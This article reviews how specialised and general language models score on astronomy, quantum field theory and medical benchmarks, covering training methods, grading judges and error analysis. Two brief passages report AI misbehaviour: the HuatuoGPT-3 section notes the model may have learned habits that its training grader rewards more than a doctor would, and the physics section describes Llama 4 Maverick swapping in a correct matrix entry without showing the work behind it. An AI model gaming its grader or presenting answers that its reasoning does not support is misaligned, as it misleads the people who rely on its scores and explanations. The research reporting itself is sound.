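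| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.708 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.681 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.654 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.431 |
| AstroSage-70B | 0.333 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.328 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.260 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.120 |
| AstroSage-8B | 0.100 |
| AstroLLaMA-3-8B | 0.083 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.034 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 0.017 |

AstroSage-70B scored 68 out of 204 points, while Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which comes from the same base model, scored 53. This is the best evidence so far that the astronomers' recipe can improve problem solving. But training on papers may not have caused the improvement, because this version's fine-tuning data contained about as much text from worked solutions in science, mathematics and code as from astronomy questions.

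Newer general models did far better. GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high as AstroSage-70B without extra reasoning effort, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6 and GPT-6.1. GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model with less than a third as many weights as AstroSage-70B, scored 67 points, one fewer than AstroSage-70B.

For the smaller models, the result depends on the baseline. AstroSage-8B scored almost six times as high as Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline Lama and colleagues use. But Llama 3.1 8B is a base model, which may not respond to a question with an answer, and it scored half as high as an instruct model with only a billion weights. AstroSage-8B scored four points below Llama 3 8B Instruct, an older model that can hold a conversation. The fairest comparison would be with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was not tested. AstroLLaMA-3-8B also scored below Llama 3 8B Instruct,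 as it had on multiple-choice questions.

### How far to trust the scores

With 204 problems, chance can move a score noticeably. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and average $\bar s$, the standard error of the average is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar s\,(1-\bar s)}{204}},$$

or 0.033 for AstroSage-70B. Its lead of 0.074 over Llama 3.1 70B Instruct is then about 1.6 standard errors of the difference, and probably more, because both models answered the same problems. Lama and colleagues estimated an interval for each model by resampling the problems, but not for the difference between two models. The four-point gap between AstroSage-8B and Llama 3 8B Instruct could easily be luck.

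The choice of judge can matter more than sampling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers of five of the leading models a second time.

| Model | Score from GPT-5 | Score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Identical grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.708 | 0.694 | 87% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.654 | 0.669 | 88% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.431 | 0.532 | 62% |
| AstroSage-70B | 0.333 | 0.363 | 87% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.328 | 0.488 | 61% |

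GPT-OSS 20B ties with AstroSage-70B under the first judge but clearly leads it under the second. Lama and colleagues did not have experts settle which judge was right. Claude did not grade Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, so we don't know whether AstroSage would still lead Llama with a different judge. GPT-5.5 leads AstroSage by a large margin under both judges.

Older automatic measures, which compare an answer's wording with the reference solution, are a poor substitute for a judge. BLEU counts the short runs of words that the two texts share. Across the models, its correlation with the judge's score was −0.60, so models whose wording was closer to the reference tended to solve fewer problems. ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, did better, at 0.68. BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, was almost unrelated to correctness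 (−0.11).

AstroSage-70B had the highest BERTScore of all 14 models, ahead of GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as much. AstroSage's similarity to the reference answers may not come from its astronomy training, because Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had nearly the same BERTScore and a higher BLEU score.

In a sample of the answers, Lama and colleagues found that some models chose the right relation but never finished the derivation, made mistakes in units or algebra, or did not use a result from an earlier part of the problem. These are failures in using knowledge, and more training on papers would not obviously fix them.

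### Training on problems instead of papers

Woodward and colleagues trained their model on problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. They started with a small reasoning model from DeepSeek and about 1,000 easy problems written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept only problems that GPT-5 could also solve. The model had to give its final answer as a short program. A grading program ran this code on several sets of inputs and checked whether the results matched the reference to within a millionth.

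They compared two ways of using the same problems. One was SFT on correct solutions by Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger open model. The other was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns from its own attempts. It wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and solution $i$ received a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it passed every check and 0 if it did not. Training then weighted each solution by

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

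where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 32 rewards. Solutions with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the others less likely. If 8 of the 32 are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 32 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. At the starting model's success rate of 0.3% on the hard set, that would happen more than nine times in ten.

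| Problems | Before training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, written by a model | 39.4% | 54.1% | 58.4% |
| Medium, written by a model | 26.7% | 43.2% | 45.4% |
| Hard, written by a model | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| From textbooks and courses | 8.8% | 14.4% | 10.1% |
| From arXiv papers | 19.1% | 25.0% | 19.5% |
| TPBench | 25.7% | 31.4% | 29.0% |

SFT did better than RL on problems like those in training, but worse on problems written by people. The gains on TPBench are the least likely to come from memorised answers, because its theoretical physics problems are private. RL used far more compute, 640 GPU-hours compared with 5 for SFT, although generating solutions for all the SFT experiments had taken another 144.

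Woodward's team also used a language model to sort the mistakes in failed attempts at ten problems on which both methods had greatly improved performance. Before training, there were 721 failed attempts, with an average of 0.55 serious factual errors each. After RL there were 240, with an average of 0.28, and after SFT there were 214, with an average of 0.32. Mathematical errors per failed attempt rose from 0.50 to 0.64 after RL and to 0.60 after SFT. In one case, the model expanded $(2x-1)^2$ as $x^2-2x+1$.

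Practice at solving problems reduced factual errors more than any other kind, even without physics papers to read, probably because the model got better at retrieving facts it had already learned. The category also includes misreading the problem and contradicting an earlier result, so not every error in it is a missing fact. The team chose problems on which the model had improved, so the error counts do not describe its performance in general.

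### HuatuoGPT-3

*HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adapted general models to medicine using RL, without adding a CPT or SFT stage. Its largest model started from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba. The RL training data had 30,000 multiple-choice medical questions and 40,000 open-ended tasks, three-quarters of which were medical.

Half of the open-ended tasks came from published case reports. GPT-5 Chat turned each report into a request and a list of up to eight grading criteria. One task was to write a referral letter for a patient with a bulging artery in her arm and poor kidney function. A letter gained points for explaining why a scan with contrast dye had to wait, and lost points for adding medical history that was not in the case. A small language model used these criteria to grade answers during training.

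| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | HuatuoGPT-3-27B | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional, written answers | 33.3 | 71.4 | 62.5 |
| HealthBench, written answers | 55.5 | 70.1 | 57.8 |
| Medbullets, exam questions | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical exam questions | 84.8 | 87.5 | 87.6 |
| MedXpertQA, expert exam questions | 40.8 | 48.1 | 64.4 |

HuatuoGPT-3, which has 27 billion parameters, beat one of OpenAI's strongest models on written answers. It had been trained with similar grading criteria, which GPT-5 Chat wrote from an example in HealthBench's style. Its scores on exam questions improved much less, and on the hardest exam it remained 16 points behind.

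A model can learn to write much better clinical answers, by the graders' standards, while barely improving on expert exam questions. Chen and colleagues found this with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B-Base. When they rewarded only written answers, its HealthBench score rose from 22.1 to 63.7, but its MedXpertQA score rose only from 11.7 to 12.5. When they rewarded only exam answers, its MedXpertQA score rose to 24.8, but its HealthBench score rose only to 24.2. With both rewards, it scored 65.4 on HealthBench and 24.9 on MedXpertQA.

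After SFT on GPT-5 Chat's answers to the same tasks, the 8B model scored 30.4 on HealthBench, compared with 59.8 after ordinary RL. Chen and colleagues suggest that SFT taught the model the "surface style" of those answers, which did not help it meet criteria it had not encountered.

RL is also limited, because it can reward only what a model already produces. To show this, Chen's group invented a drug called AHA-Medicine and mentioned it only in example answers. Ordinary RL does not use such examples, so the model never produced the name. The group's method adds one answer from a stronger model to the model's attempts and strengthens the training signal from words in that answer that the model gives a low probability. With this method, the model learned the name within seven steps. The program drops the added answer once one of the model's own attempts scores at least as well. HuatuoGPT-3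 was trained this way without a separate SFT stage, but its training still relied on example answers.

Language models graded the written answers. GPT-4.1, which graded HealthBench, agreed fairly well with a doctor on 200 grading decisions (a kappa of 0.72). The smaller grader used in training agreed less (0.62), so the model may have learned some habits that this grader scores higher than a doctor would.

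### Right answers with steps missing

General models have also become much better at theoretical physics without special training. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, ranging from hard graduate exercises to easy research questions. GPT-6.1 Sol solved all of them, and eleven other models solved more than 95%. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct solved 41.3%.

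Weaker models mostly applied the wrong physics, while stronger ones usually chose the right method but dropped a factor or replaced the problem's convention with a more familiar one. Kimi K3, for example, derived the correct expression for a charge and then rescaled it to match the usual definition, even though the problem specified a different one.

Some correct answers had derivations that did not support them. Claude Opus 5, acting as judge, found this in an average of 7.2% of each model's correct answers. The rate was roughly 20% to 40% for the Llama models, while strong models rarely did this. For example, Llama 4 Maverick calculated one entry of a matrix as $28h^2+8h$, then replaced it with $8h^2+4h$ without explanation and got the right determinant. It had probably memorised the correct entry.

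Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grading the Unspoken*, tested whether models could supply the steps that experts leave out. They took 12 statements that physicists often make without a full argument, such as the claim that continuous symmetries cannot break spontaneously in one spatial dimension. Each model had to explain why each statement is true. An answer could earn one point each for a correct statement, the key concept, a chain of reasoning, the unstated steps, and further insight.

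Each of the ten models made a correct statement on at least 11 of the 12 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the unstated steps on 11 questions, GPT-5.2 on seven, Qwen3.5 397B on six, and the other seven models on between one and three. In one typical failure, GPT-4.1 calculated the spin of the right excitation but did not explain why that excitation counts as a local particle, so its conclusion did not follow.

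Yu and colleagues added a hint to one question, which described an apparent contradiction between two statements about anomalies. The hint was to check whether "anomaly" meant the same thing in both statements, and it contained no new physics. Seven of the ten models scored higher with it. Qwen3.5 went from 0 to 4 out of 5, but GPT-4.1 fell from 3 to 1. Qwen3.5 apparently had the knowledge but did not apply it until it got the hint. This is a single question, and the test dates from April 2026, so newer models may leave out fewer steps.

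### What a specialised model still offers

AstroSage-70B's main strength is how much astronomy it recalls for its size. It matches much more expensive general models on multiple-choice astronomy questions. For a job such as tagging every astronomy paper by topic, recall and low cost may matter more than the ability to finish a derivation. Retrieval can give a general model some of the same facts, but the model then has to process extra text with every question.

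Astronomers can also run AstroSage on their own machines, but the same is true of open general models. Lama's group typically ran models of up to 20 billion weights on a single GPU, whereas models with 70 billion could need several. For olympiad problems, GPT-OSS 20B would therefore need less hardware than AstroSage, and it scored at least as well.

A newer starting model could change this trade-off. Qwen3.8-27B, which Chen's group adapted for medicine, solved 80% of Liu's quantum field theory problems before any medical training. It solved nearly twice the share that Llama 3.1 70B Instruct did, though it has well under half as many weights.
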